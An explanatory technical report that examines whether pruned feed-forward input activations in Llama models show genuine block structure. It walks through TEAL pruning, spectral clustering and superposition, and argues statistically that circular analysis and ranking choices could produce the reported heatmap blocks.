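# Block structure in transformer feed-forward activations: what pruning shows and whether it reflects latent features

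## What are feed-forward activations, and what would block structure in them mean?

Almost all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and revises that list in a stack of layers before predicting the next token. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward layer, which works on each token separately. Activations are the numbers that pass through these parts while the model runs. They change from token to token, whereas the weights, the numbers the model learned in training, stay fixed.

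Feed-forward activations in current models look unstructured, and almost none are zero. Sun, Nittala and Burkholz (2026), in *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise*, argued that the activations have a hidden structure. After setting small activations in Llama models to zero and regrouping the rest, they saw approximate blocks, each pairing some tokens with some positions in the activation vector. They interpreted these blocks as latent features that noise had hidden. Whether they are right depends partly on where in the layer the activations are measured and partly on what counts as a block.

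### One token through a Llama layer

Llama is Meta's family of models with downloadable weights. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) uses Llama's design as its standard description of a modern transformer because that design strongly influenced later open models such as Qwen and Mistral.

The model represents each token as a vector *h*, which has 4,096 coordinates in Llama-3-8B. This vector is called the residual stream. Each attention block and each feed-forward layer computes something from it and adds the result back.

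Before the feed-forward layer does anything, the model normalises the vector. *LLaMA* (2023) gives training stability as the reason, and names the method, RMSNorm. As *Stacking Your Transformers* (2024) writes it out, the method divides every coordinate by the root mean square of the whole vector and then multiplies it by a learned gain, one number per coordinate:

x_i = gain_i · h_i / √( (h_1² + … + h_d²) / d )

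The gain can change which coordinates are largest. Take a made-up stream with four coordinates, (6, 2, −2, 2). Dividing by the root mean square gives about (1.73, 0.58, −0.58, 0.58). Applying gains of 0.2, 1, 1 and 2 then gives (0.35, 0.58, −0.58, 1.15), so the coordinate that was largest is now the smallest in magnitude. Theorists often fold the gain into the weight matrices that come next, which doesn't change the layer's output but does change the values a researcher reads off. A rule that zeroed everything below 1 would keep only the first coordinate if the gain were folded away, but only the fourth if it were left in place.

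The normalised vector *x* then goes through three weight matrices, called gate, up and down:

output = down · ( SiLU(gate · x) ⊙ (up · x) )

The gate and up matrices each turn *x* into a longer vector, typically three or four times as long (14,336 entries in Llama-3-8B). The function SiLU acts on each entry separately. It multiplies an entry *z* by a factor between 0 and 1 that grows with *z*, so large positive entries stay almost unchanged and large negative ones become almost zero. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two long vectors entry by entry. The down matrix then brings the product back to the original length, and the model adds the result to the residual stream.

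### Input activations and hidden activations

Researchers can read activations at several points along this path, and their names vary between papers. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, distinguish input, gate, up-projection and intermediate vectors. Two matter most here. The input activations are the vector *x*, which the gate and up matrices multiply. The hidden activations, which Szatkowski and colleagues call "intermediate", are the product inside the brackets, which the down matrix multiplies.

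Unlike input activations, hidden activations have passed through an elementwise nonlinearity. Suppose the up branch gives 2 for some hidden entry. If the gate branch gives 4, SiLU returns about 3.93 and the hidden activation is 7.86. If the gate branch gives −4, SiLU returns about −0.07 and the hidden activation is −0.14. So the layer can switch single hidden entries nearly off. Older models used ReLU instead of SiLU. ReLU turns every negative number into exactly zero, and about 95% of hidden activations in those models were zeros.

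Input activations have no such switch, because normalization doesn't turn a coordinate off for some tokens and leave it on for others. RMSNorm rescales the whole vector by one common factor, and the gain multiplies each coordinate by a fixed factor that is the same for every token. The elementwise function also makes individual coordinates of the hidden layer special. Theory gives no reason for this to be true of the residual stream, although Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) confirm in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that some of its coordinates are special in practice.

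*Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues, 2024) plots activations from three depths of Llama-3-8B. Apart from some outliers, the values entering the feed-forward layers roughly followed a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. The hidden activations looked more like a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak at zero and heavier tails. A bell curve has no natural gap between "on" and "off", so anyone who wants zeros among the input activations has to choose a cut-off.

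Sun, Nittala and Burkholz report blocks in the input activations, where such structure is less expected than in the hidden activations. There is much more evidence about hidden activations, but it doesn't necessarily apply to input activations.

### Pruning activations and pruning weights

Imposing a cut-off of this kind is called activation pruning. Liu and colleagues' method, TEAL, first runs generic text through the model and records the activations entering a given weight matrix. It then finds the threshold below which a chosen share of their absolute values falls, say 50%. Whenever the model runs after that, TEAL sets every activation whose absolute value is at or below the threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Because the threshold is fixed in advance, the sparsity level (the share of zeros) is an average, and a particular token may lose more or fewer than half its coordinates.

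Setting coordinates to zero is meant to make the model faster. When coordinate 7 of *x* is zero, column 7 of the gate and up matrices is multiplied by zero, so the computer doesn't need to fetch it from memory. Liu and colleagues report generating text up to 1.8 times as fast at 50% sparsity.

Weight pruning permanently sets some of the network's weights to zero, so every token passes through the same reduced network. Activation pruning leaves the weights unchanged and may zero coordinate 7 for one token but keep it for the next, so it can produce a pattern in which different tokens keep different coordinates.

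In a side experiment, Liu and colleagues zeroed hidden activations in a middle layer of Llama-2-7B. With one input at a time, they could zero roughly 60% of the activations. When four inputs had to share a single pattern of zeros, they could zero only about 38% for the same error. This suggests that the inputs did not all rely on the same entries, but it doesn't show that they fall into groups.

### What a block is

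The activations for a text form a table with one row per token and one column per coordinate of the activation vector. The table has block structure if the tokens fall into groups and each group has large activations mainly on its own group of coordinates. The blocks may be invisible at first because the rows and columns of a group need not be next to each other. The invented example below shows the absolute values of the activations for six tokens, A to F, on six coordinates.

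| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| D | 0 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| E | 1 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| F | 9 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 0 |

Moving whole rows and whole columns, without changing a single entry, gives this:

| Token | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **9** | **8** | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
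| D | **7** | **9** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 0 | **8** | **7** | 2 | 1 |
| F | 1 | 2 | **9** | **8** | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | **7** | **9** |
| E | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | **8** | **7** |

The bold entries average 8 and the rest average 1. Setting every entry of 2 or less to zero would leave three clean blocks along the diagonal and a sparsity of two thirds. In their theory, Sun, Nittala and Burkholz assume a clean table like this one, exactly zero outside its blocks, and add random noise to every cell. According to them, pruning a real model's activations removes some of that noise.

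Programs can find such orderings. *A demo of the Spectral Co-Clustering algorithm*, from the software library scikit-learn, plants blocks in a table of small values, shuffles the rows and columns, and recovers the blocks perfectly. The demo's programmers knew the blocks existed because they put them in, but nobody knows beforehand whether a language model's activations contain any.

### Latent features, superposition, autoencoders and experts

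A latent feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in French". *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) treats features as directions in activation space, as does much later work. On this view, an activation vector is approximately a sum of feature directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. A direction may lie along one coordinate or spread over hundreds of them.

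Superposition is the idea that a model represents more features than it has coordinates. The features' directions then cannot all be at right angles, so reading one feature picks up some interference from others. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give the smallest possible case, two on-off features stored in a single number as the first minus the second. A value of 1 means that only the first is present, and −1 that only the second is. The code fails when both are present, because the result is 0, the same as when neither is. But if each feature occurs independently in 5% of inputs, both occur together in only one input in 400, so saving a coordinate is worth the occasional error.

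Superposition complicates the search for blocks because it lets features share coordinates, while block structure assigns each coordinate to one group. The two can coexist if features share coordinates only within a block. But if features spread freely over all 4,096 coordinates, a table of coordinates may not show any blocks, even if the features themselves are well organized.

To look for directions instead of coordinates, researchers use sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. In the form that Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, write down, a vector *v* becomes

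ReLU(v · W_enc + b_enc) · W_dec + b_dec

The encoder matrix W_enc computes one score per learned direction, ReLU sets the negative scores to zero, and the decoder matrix W_dec adds up the directions whose scores remain. The two *b* terms are learned offsets. Training rewards an accurate copy of the input vector and penalises non-zero scores. The autoencoder that Ye and colleagues used for Llama-3.1-8B has around 32,000 directions for vectors of 4,096 coordinates.

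A mixture of experts builds division into the model by replacing a layer with several sub-networks, the experts, and a router that activates only a few of them for each token. Mixtral 8×7B, for example, uses about 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters per token. If groups of tokens really did pair with groups of coordinates, one could give each pair its own expert, which could exclude the noise in all the other coordinates. Sun, Nittala and Burkholz set out to prove this advantage, and they offer the blocks in ordinary Llama models as motivation for assuming data with this structure.

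### Three things "modular" can mean

They call the structure they see "modular", a word that can cover at least three claims:

1. Some coordinates are correlated, meaning that they tend to be large on the same tokens.
2. The coordinates fall into distinct groups.
3. The groups correspond to things the model represents and uses.

Correlation is the easiest claim to establish: compute how similar each pair of columns is and check that the similarities exceed chance. But it is a weak claim, because a single influence that raised all coordinates together on some tokens would make every pair correlated without creating any groups.

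Coordinates form distinct groups when similarity is high within groups and low between them, with few pairs of intermediate similarity. Coordinates could instead form a chain, in which each resembles its neighbours and the resemblance fades with distance. Many of them would be correlated, but no place to divide the chain would be better than any other. To show that groups exist, a study would therefore need to compare the data with data that lack groups, and to show that the same groups reappear on new text.

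The claim about what the model represents and uses is two claims, which again need different evidence. Shi and colleagues lay out six levels of claim about a feature. Representation, near the bottom, requires only that some decoder can predict the feature from the activations better than a guess made without them. Causal use, much higher, requires a researcher to intervene on the feature and see the model's behaviour change as the claim predicts. For example, if a decoder could tell from a block whether a sentence's subject is plural, the block would represent number. Showing that the model uses this information would require a further experiment in which removing the block disrupts verb agreement.

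That experiment also needs a counterpart, because removing almost any part of a network does some damage. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, use a standard from neuroscience called double dissociation, in which removing one part harms one function but spares another, and removing a second part does the reverse. They also point out that two functions can be separable in this sense even if every neuron takes part in both, because the separate parts may be directions that each involve many neurons. So a model may have modules even if its table of activations has no blocks.

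A network can also be visibly divided into parts without those parts having different functions. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) built small networks with modular wiring and found that the modules did not in general specialise in different functions. These modules were in the connections, not in a table of activations, so the result applies to Llama only by analogy. But even though Béna and Goodman had set the boundaries themselves, they still had to test separately what each module did.

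## What did pruning show in Llama's feed-forward inputs?

Sun and colleagues' evidence for blocks in Llama is a set of heatmaps. They passed Wikipedia text through two Llama models, pruned the input activations with TEAL, sorted the coordinates into 20 groups, matched each token to one group, and plotted the reordered table. Patches of high values run along the diagonal. The rest of their paper, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, is mostly theory.

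### How TEAL picks the activations to zero

TEAL needs one threshold *t* for each weight matrix. For a target sparsity level *p*, Liu and colleagues define it by

(1/n) · Σ P(|x_i| ≤ t) = p

Here *n* is the number of coordinates, and P(|x_i| ≤ t) is the probability that coordinate *i* is no larger than *t* in absolute value.

Sparsity has to equal *p* only on average across coordinates, so pruning can zero some coordinates far more often than others. Suppose all coordinates follow bell curves centred on zero, half with a standard deviation of 0.5 and half with a standard deviation of 2. A threshold of 1 then zeroes the narrow coordinates on about 95% of tokens and the wide ones on about 38%, for an overall sparsity of 67%. The pruned table would have nearly empty columns and fairly full ones even if every token had its largest values in the same coordinates.

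Pruning by size alone also ignores the weights. A small activation can matter more than a larger one if it multiplies a column of large weights. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, but they kept the simple rule because it worked well in practice. The values bunch around zero, so many of them are very small. They also calculated how much damage to expect if activations and weights were independent draws from bell curves. Relative to the size of the matrix's output, the error is

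√( p − 2t · φ(t) )

with *t* measured in standard deviations and φ(t) the height of the standard bell curve at *t*. At 50% sparsity this comes to about 0.27, whereas zeroing a random half of the activations would give √0.5, or about 0.71. Real activations and weights are not independent, as Liu and colleagues point out. Still, the calculation shows that removing small values can be fairly cheap in data with no latent features and no noise, simply because they are small.

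A Llama layer has seven weight matrices, four in its attention block and three in its feed-forward layer. Uniform thresholds prune the same share of the input to each matrix, while greedy thresholds let the share vary. Greedy thresholds come from a search that starts with no pruning. At each step, the search tries pruning each matrix's input a little more, one matrix at a time, measures how far the layer's output moves from the original, and keeps the increase that changes the output least. The steps are larger for small matrices, so that every step adds the same amount to the layer's overall sparsity. On Llama-3-8B, the search takes less than an hour on one graphics processor, and greedy thresholds gave better accuracy than uniform ones at every sparsity level that Liu and colleagues compared.

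Greedy thresholds make "70%" harder to interpret, because it is then an average over a layer's seven matrices. In Llama-3-70B, Liu and colleagues found that the input to the down matrix tolerated the most pruning and the input to up the least, with the input to gate in between. They reported a similar tendency in the other models they analysed. Sun and colleagues mostly used greedy thresholds and mostly looked at the input to up. Their 70% heatmaps therefore probably contain fewer than 70% zeros, though the paper doesn't give the actual share.

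### From activations to a heatmap

Sun and colleagues fed the models text from the validation portion of WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, in sequences of 1,024 tokens. The activations at each layer they examined form a table with one row per token and 4,096 columns. The researchers pruned these activations at nominal levels of 0% (no pruning), 40% and 70%, using ready-made thresholds from FasterDecoding's *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models*, the public code repository for TEAL.

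They then measured how similar the coordinates were to one another. The cosine similarity of two columns *a* and *b* is

Σ a_t · b_t / ( √(Σ a_t²) · √(Σ b_t²) )

where the sums run over the tokens *t*. It is 1 if the two columns are proportional, −1 if they are proportional with opposite signs, and near 0 if they have little to do with each other. In the invented table with tokens A to F, columns 2 and 5 have a similarity of 0.97, and columns 1 and 2 have a similarity of 0.20.

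Sun and colleagues used spectral clustering to group the coordinates by these similarities. The method treats coordinates as points joined by links, with stronger links between more similar coordinates, and looks for a division that cuts as little link strength as possible without splitting off tiny groups. It computes a few eigenvectors of a matrix built from the links, which give each coordinate a short list of numbers, and puts coordinates with similar lists in the same group. The user must choose the number of groups, and Sun and colleagues chose 20 for every heatmap, an average of about 205 coordinates per group.

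The scikit-learn demo groups rows and columns at the same time, but Sun and colleagues grouped the columns first. To group the tokens afterwards, they replaced the size of each activation with its percentile rank, averaged the ranks over the coordinates in each group, and assigned every token to the group where its average was highest.

Token A in the invented table has the values 1, 9, 0, 2, 8 and 1. Ranking these from 0 to 1 within the row gives an average rank of 0.9 for columns 2 and 5, 0.45 for columns 1 and 4, and 0.15 for columns 3 and 6, so A joins columns 2 and 5. A token joins the group with the highest average even if it is only slightly higher than the next. This is one reason to expect some brightness on the diagonal in almost any data.

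Finally, they reordered the table so that each group of coordinates and its tokens formed one block on the diagonal. The heatmaps show percentile ranks because a few extreme activations would otherwise dominate the colours.

### What the heatmaps show

Sun and colleagues repeated the whole procedure at all three sparsity levels for each of the following combinations. Both models have 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31.

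| Model | Input to | Layers | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | up | 0, 16, 31 | greedy |
| Llama-3.1-8B | up | 0, 16, 31 | greedy |
| Llama-2-7B | gate | 0 | greedy |
| Llama-2-7B | up | 0 | uniform |

They report approximate blocks across these settings, including the unpruned ones. The blocks were more pronounced in earlier layers and at higher sparsity levels.

The pattern appears in two models and at three depths, so a quirk of one layer could not explain it. The last two rows of the table show that the pattern doesn't depend on one particular threshold, at least in layer 0 of Llama-2-7B, but they don't show it in new places. The gate and up matrices multiply the same vector *x*, so their unpruned tables should be identical, and after pruning they can differ only through the choice of threshold. Likewise, the uniform and greedy thresholds are applied to much the same activations.

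The blocks are clearest in the early layers. In layer 0, the model has added only one attention block's output to the token's embedding, the fixed list of numbers it looks up for each token. Two occurrences of the same word should therefore still have similar vectors, and any stretch of Wikipedia repeats "the", "of" and the comma many times. The blocks in layer 0 could simply be groups of these recurring tokens. Such groups would be a real pattern, and a token's identity is a latent feature of a sort, but they would reveal little about what the model works out from context. Sun and colleagues don't list the tokens in each block, which would be an easy way to check. Blocks in layers 16 and 31 would be better evidence for more abstract features, but they are less pronounced.

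Sun and colleagues recomputed the groups and the order of the tokens for every heatmap, and they warn that blocks in different heatmaps are not directly comparable. The third block at 40% sparsity, for example, might share hardly any coordinates with the third block at 70%. The 0%, 40% and 70% heatmaps alone therefore don't show that pruning removes noise from a pattern that was already there. One could test this by finding the groups once in the unpruned activations, keeping that order, and checking whether the same blocks stand out more as the threshold rises. Sun and colleagues don't report trying this.

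### Blocks as features hidden by noise

In the lay summary they wrote for the conference, Sun and colleagues compare a mixture of experts, which filters out noise, to someone following one conversation in a crowded room.

The paper varies in how strongly it claims that the blocks reflect latent features. The main text says the heatmap of layer 0 "demonstrates" that a model's latent feature space can have block structure, while the appendix says the same heatmap provides "initial evidence". The appendix wording seems about right, since the heatmaps give little more than a reason to look further.

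They also caution that the pruned activations are "not necessarily noise", but maintain that zeroing them has little effect on the model's performance. This is fair at 40% sparsity but not at 70%, where Liu and colleagues measured a considerable loss for Llama-3-8B.

Another difficulty is that the theory's noise term has more than one meaning. It can stand for random disturbances of the input, but Sun and colleagues also let it stand for interference and for a lack of clear modularity in the activations. In that second sense, any departure from the blocks counts as noise, so almost any table could be described as blocks plus noise. The description is informative only if the blocks account for a large part of the table.

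Another of their experiments bears on what the groups contain. They trained simple classifiers on the activations of T5-small, a small language model from Google, and again needed groups of coordinates. There they note that ordinary spectral clustering may group coordinates that are correlated but irrelevant to the classification task. To avoid this, they computed a Fisher score *F* for each coordinate, which is high if the coordinate's average differs a lot between classes compared with its spread within them. They then adjusted the cosine similarity *S* of each pair:

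A_ij = S_ij · exp( −|F_i − F_j| )

Two coordinates that separate the classes equally well keep their full similarity, while a pair with very different scores loses most of it. The description of the Llama heatmaps mentions only plain cosine similarity. By Sun and colleagues' reasoning, the 20 groups may therefore consist of coordinates that are correlated but not relevant to any particular task.

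### What Sun and colleagues did not report

The largest omission is a number for how strong the blocks are, so readers have to judge by eye. One possible measure is the share of surviving activations that fall inside the diagonal blocks. With 20 groups of equal size, those blocks cover 5% of the table, so about 5% of the surviving activations would fall there if they were scattered at random. Shares of 8% and 60% would support very different conclusions.

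They also didn't run the procedure on control data, such as shuffled activations, to see what it yields when there are no blocks. They don't report whether the groups found on some of the text reappear on the rest, or what happens with 10 or 40 groups instead of 20. They don't label any block, so we don't know whether the tokens in a block have anything in common, such as topic, part of speech or position in the text.

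Some steps are also described too vaguely to repeat exactly. For example, Sun and colleagues don't say how they handled negative similarities. Input activations can be positive or negative, so many pairs of coordinates probably have negative similarity, but standard spectral clustering is designed for similarities of zero or more. Taking absolute values would group coordinates that always move in opposite directions. Setting negative similarities to zero would treat those coordinates as unrelated, and adding 1 to every similarity would make them the most dissimilar pairs. Each choice could produce different groups.

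The percentile ranks raise a similar problem. An activation could be ranked against the other values for its token, the other values for its coordinate, or the whole table. If it is ranked within its token, most tokens will be assigned to a group of coordinates that are large on all tokens. Ranking within each coordinate would remove that group's advantage.

Pruning adds ties, because at 70% sparsity most entries are exactly zero and share one rank. That rank could be 0, 0.35 or 0.7, depending on the convention, and the choice can change which group a token is assigned to. Suppose half of a token's activations in group P survive, with an average rank of 0.95, and 70% survive in group Q, with an average rank of 0.75. Q has the higher overall average rank if zeros rank at 0 (0.525 to 0.475), but P does if they rank at 0.7 (0.825 to 0.735).

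Several smaller details are missing too:

- Sun and colleagues don't give the number of tokens in the heatmaps.
- They don't say whether they pruned the whole model while it ran or only the activations they plotted. In the first case, the input to layer 31 would already carry the effects of pruning in all the layers before it.
- FasterDecoding lists ready-made thresholds for Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral models, but not for Llama-3.1. Sun and colleagues may have reused those for Llama-3-8B or computed new ones with the repository's scripts.
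- Liu and colleagues found that pruning the first few tokens of a text does unusual damage, and they left the first half of each text unpruned in some of their accuracy tests. Whether Sun and colleagues spared any tokens is unclear.
- The caption of the main heatmap gives layer 0 of Llama-2-7B, but the appendix describes it as layer 2. Layer 0 is more likely, because a heatmap in the appendix has the same description as the main one and is also labelled layer 0.

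The analysis code would settle most of these points, but it doesn't seem to be public. As of December 2026, there also seems to be no replication or published critique.

The closest to independent support comes from *SEAP* (2025), which prunes a model differently for each type of task. It compared how active each coordinate was on prompts from different tasks. Two random sets of prompts from the same task often had remarkably consistent high-activation coordinates, while very different tasks had different ones. This design avoids two weaknesses of the Llama heatmaps, because the tasks were defined before anyone looked at the activations and the comparison of random subsets tests whether the pattern repeats. *SEAP* also infers that different tasks use disjoint sets of coordinates, but the comparison doesn't establish this, because two tasks can differ in their most active coordinates and still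 share most of the others. The analysis also averages over whole prompts, so it doesn't show whether individual tokens fall into groups.

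## Would the same procedure draw blocks in data that has none?

The same procedure would draw at least faint blocks in data that has none. Sun and colleagues colour the heatmap by the same ranks that they use to assign tokens to groups, and a token's highest group average can't be lower than its average over all the groups. The important question is how much brighter this makes the diagonal.

Simple arithmetic is enough to answer this question for idealised data. The calculations below are original to this report, though some rely on published theorems. Nobody seems to have checked the calculations against real activations.

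### The diagonal in pure noise

Take a table with 4,096 coordinates that are independent of one another and equally variable. Divide them into 20 equal groups of about 205 before looking at the data, and rank the absolute values for each token from 0 to 1. The ranks are spread evenly, so they have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1/√12, or about 0.289. An average over 205 of them varies much less, with a standard deviation of

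0.289 / √205 ≈ 0.020

Each token therefore has 20 group averages close to 0.5, and the procedure picks the largest. The largest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen group averages 0.5 + 1.87 × 0.020, or about 0.54, while the other 19 average just under 0.50.

Pure noise gives a diagonal, but it is easy to miss because single cells inside a block still range from 0 to 1 and only their average shifts. The shift would be easier to see if the plotting software blended neighbouring cells, as it may when a table has more columns than the picture has pixels across.

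The effect would be stronger in the real procedure because spectral clustering can return groups of unequal size, and the averages of small groups vary more. The average of a group of 20 coordinates has a standard deviation of 0.065 instead of 0.020, so a group that small has the highest average more often and looks brighter when it does.

The procedure also groups the coordinates using the same tokens that it later displays. In a sample of 1,024 tokens, two unrelated coordinates typically have a chance correlation of about 0.03 in one direction or the other, and clustering tends to put together coordinates whose chance correlations are positive. A standard result about random matrices, the Marchenko–Pastur law, limits how much this can help. With *T* tokens and equal groups, it can multiply the standard deviation of a group average by at most about

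1 + √(4096 / T)

For 1,024 tokens the factor is 3, which would put the diagonal at 0.61 or below. For 100,000 tokens the factor is 1.2 and the limit is about 0.55. We don't know how many tokens Sun and colleagues' heatmaps use, so we can't tell which limit is closer to their case.

This is a case of using the same data to select something and then to measure it, which neuroscientists call circular analysis or double dipping. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues count sorting as a form of selection in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009). They analysed brain scans of people who looked at pictures of objects while doing one of two tasks. They first used all the scans to select voxels (small volumes of brain) that responded differently between conditions. Then they split the scans into two halves and used the activity patterns in one half to try to identify the task and the type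 of object in the other. Accuracy was above 90%, where guessing would give 50%.

Replacing the scans with random numbers gave equally high accuracy. When the researchers corrected the selection, accuracy fell to chance for the random numbers and for the task, but only to about 75% for the type of object, so one of the two effects was real but exaggerated. Circularity likewise makes a bright diagonal poor evidence for the blocks in Llama, though they could still be real, as the object effect was.

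### Weak correlation is enough for a visible diagonal

Independent coordinates are an extreme case, and real activations almost certainly have some correlations. Suppose that the ranks of any two coordinates in the same group have a correlation of 0.1, and that different groups are unrelated. The standard deviation of a group average is then

0.289 × √( (1 + 204 × 0.1) / 205 ) ≈ 0.093

This is more than four times as large as before, because averaging 205 coordinates cancels their separate variation but not the variation they share. The chosen group now averages about 0.67 and the others about 0.49, a difference that should be easy to see.

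In this example, only the coordinates form groups. Every token has some level in all 20 groups, and the procedure sorts the tokens by their highest level. The diagonal can come out the same even when the coordinates don't form groups. For example, the 4,096 coordinates could lie on a circle with no natural divisions, with a rank correlation that falls steadily from 0.15 between neighbours to zero at a distance of 205 places. Cutting this circle into 20 equal arcs gives an average correlation of 0.1 within each arc, and the diagonal is again about 0.67.

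A correlation of 0.1 is stronger than it looks, however, because it is between absolute sizes, the most natural reading of Sun and colleagues' ranking of "activation magnitudes". If the activations follow bell curves, their signed values need a correlation of about 0.4 to give a rank correlation of 0.1 between sizes. A signed correlation of 0.1 would raise the diagonal only to about 0.56. The brightness of the diagonal we should expect from Llama's ordinary correlations therefore depends on how strongly the sizes of its activations vary together, which someone would have to measure.

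### Clustering returns as many groups as the user asks for

Spectral clustering would divide the circle, or pure noise, into 20 groups because the user requested 20. The 20 blocks in each heatmap are therefore not evidence that Llama's activations contain 20 natural groups.

Similarity can be much higher inside groups than between them even when the data has no real groups. *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* (Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, 2004) shows this for a network of 200 nodes in which every pair has the same 2% chance of a link, so there are no built-in modules. A random division into seven modules would leave about 8 links inside each, but one can typically find a division with about 36 inside each, which is around 250 of the network's 400 links. There are so many ways to divide 200 nodes that some of them collect far more links than average by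 chance. Such a network can score as high on the usual measure of modularity as one with modules built in.

The danger is smaller for Llama than their example suggests. By their approximate formula, the effect shrinks as each node gets more links, and in a table of cosine similarities almost every pair of coordinates has a link of some strength. But their recommendation to always compare a network's modularity with that of a random network still applies.

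### Does pruning sharpen the blocks?

Sun and colleagues found more pronounced blocks at higher sparsity levels, which fits their view that pruning removes noise from a hidden pattern. To see what pruning does when there is no such pattern, we can consider two coordinates *x* and *y* that are jointly Gaussian, meaning that any weighted sum of them follows a bell curve. Both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation *r* is small. Over many tokens, their cosine similarity is also *r*.

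Pruning replaces *x* with g(x), which equals *x* if |x| is above the threshold *t* and 0 otherwise. Hadad, Erez and Yu (2017), in *An Inequality for the Correlation of Two Functions*, use a classical result, Mehler's formula, to write averages of such products as a power series in *r*. With E for the average over tokens, the formula gives here

E[ g(x) · g(y) ] = a² · r + (terms in r³ and higher), where a = E[ x · g(x) ]

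The even powers drop out because pruning treats positive and negative values alike. When *r* is small, only the first term matters.

Since g(x) is always either *x* or 0, x · g(x) is the same as g(x)². So *a* is also the average square of a pruned coordinate, which is what we divide by to get the cosine similarity. The result is a² · r / a, or simply a · r. The factor *a* is the share of the squared activation that survives pruning. At sparsity *p* it equals

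a = (1 − p) + 2t · φ(t)

where φ(t) is again the height of the bell curve at *t*. At 70% sparsity, *t* is 1.04 and *a* is 0.30 + 0.48, or about 0.78. At 40% it is 0.96.

Zeroing the smallest 70% of activations lowers a similarity of *r* to about 0.78*r*. Chance similarities between unrelated coordinates stay about as large as before, so real groups become harder to find. No other threshold would raise the similarity either, because functions applied separately to two jointly Gaussian variables cannot strengthen their correlation. This is a theorem of Gebelein and Lancaster, and *A Simple Method for Obtaining the Maximal Correlation Coefficient and Related Characterizations* (Papadatos and Xifara, 2012) gives a short proof.

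Pruning can still change which coordinates look most alike, because TEAL applies one threshold to coordinates with different spreads. Suppose again that half the coordinates are narrow, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the other half are wide, with a standard deviation of 2, and the threshold is 1. A pair of wide coordinates then keeps 97% of its similarity, a narrow pair keeps 26%, and a mixed pair keeps 50%. The wide coordinates may stand out as a group even though no pair has become more similar.

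If the blocks in Llama do become sharper, and not just different, something other than Gaussian correlation must be responsible. This is possible because the input activations are only roughly Gaussian, and Liu and colleagues note heavy tails in some activations. Even if each coordinate were exactly Gaussian, pairs of coordinates might not be jointly Gaussian.

Heavy tails can sharpen blocks if the large values of different coordinates tend to fall on the same tokens while the small values are unrelated. Noisy latent features would have this effect. Suppose 5% of tokens belong to a block, and every coordinate in the block is higher on those tokens by three standard deviations of the noise. Pruning at 70% then raises the coordinates' similarity from 0.31 to 0.37. Pruning raises the similarity only if the signal is well above the noise. With a signal of one standard deviation, the similarity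 falls from 0.048 to 0.043. A rise would therefore be some evidence for Sun and colleagues' reading, but frequent words or a few tokens with extreme activations could also cause it.

Pruning can also exaggerate differences in scale. RMSNorm fixes the overall size of each token's vector before the gain, but a group of coordinates could still be larger together on some tokens. Suppose the group is 1.5 times as large as the rest on those tokens, with random signs. Without pruning, its average rank is about 0.63, against 0.50 elsewhere. At 70% sparsity, about 49% of its values survive, against 30% elsewhere.

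Tied zeros can have a similar effect in the rank plot. In pure noise with 20 groups fixed in advance, the gap between the diagonal and the rest is 0.040 before pruning. At 70% sparsity, the gap grows to 0.054 if zeros get rank 0, because every zero becomes as dark as possible. It shrinks to 0.032 if they get rank 0.35 and to 0.011 if they get rank 0.7. Part of the sharpening in the heatmaps could therefore come from the rank given to zeros.

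### Controls that would separate the explanations

All these possibilities can be tested with the same models and text. The table below gives the expected result of four controls if the blocks come only from selection, from correlated coordinates without distinct groups, or from latent features hidden by noise.

| Control | Selection only | Correlation without distinct groups | Noisy latent features |
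|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle each coordinate across tokens | Blocks as bright as in the real data | Blocks much fainter | Blocks much fainter |
| Gaussian data with the same covariance | As bright | As bright | Fainter, especially after pruning |
| Group, assign and display on separate data | Blocks vanish | Blocks remain | Blocks remain |
| Untrained model | As bright | Depends on where the correlations come from | Fainter, except for blocks of repeated tokens |

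Each comparison needs a number for the strength of the blocks, such as the average rank on the diagonal minus the average elsewhere. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a study in which standard brain-scan analysis found responses to social emotions in a dead fish, gives a simple way to turn such a number into a test. Run the whole procedure on *B* control data sets and count how many score at least as high as the real data. The p-value is

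(1 + count) / (B + 1)

With 20 control data sets it can't fall below 0.048, and with 100 it can't fall below 0.0099.

**Shuffling** randomly reorders the values within each column, independently of the other columns. It keeps every coordinate's own values, including its outliers, but destroys all relations between coordinates. This control is the easiest to run and to pass, because almost any correlation between Llama's coordinates will make the real blocks brighter than the shuffled ones. Passing it would therefore rule out only the possibility that selection alone produced the blocks.

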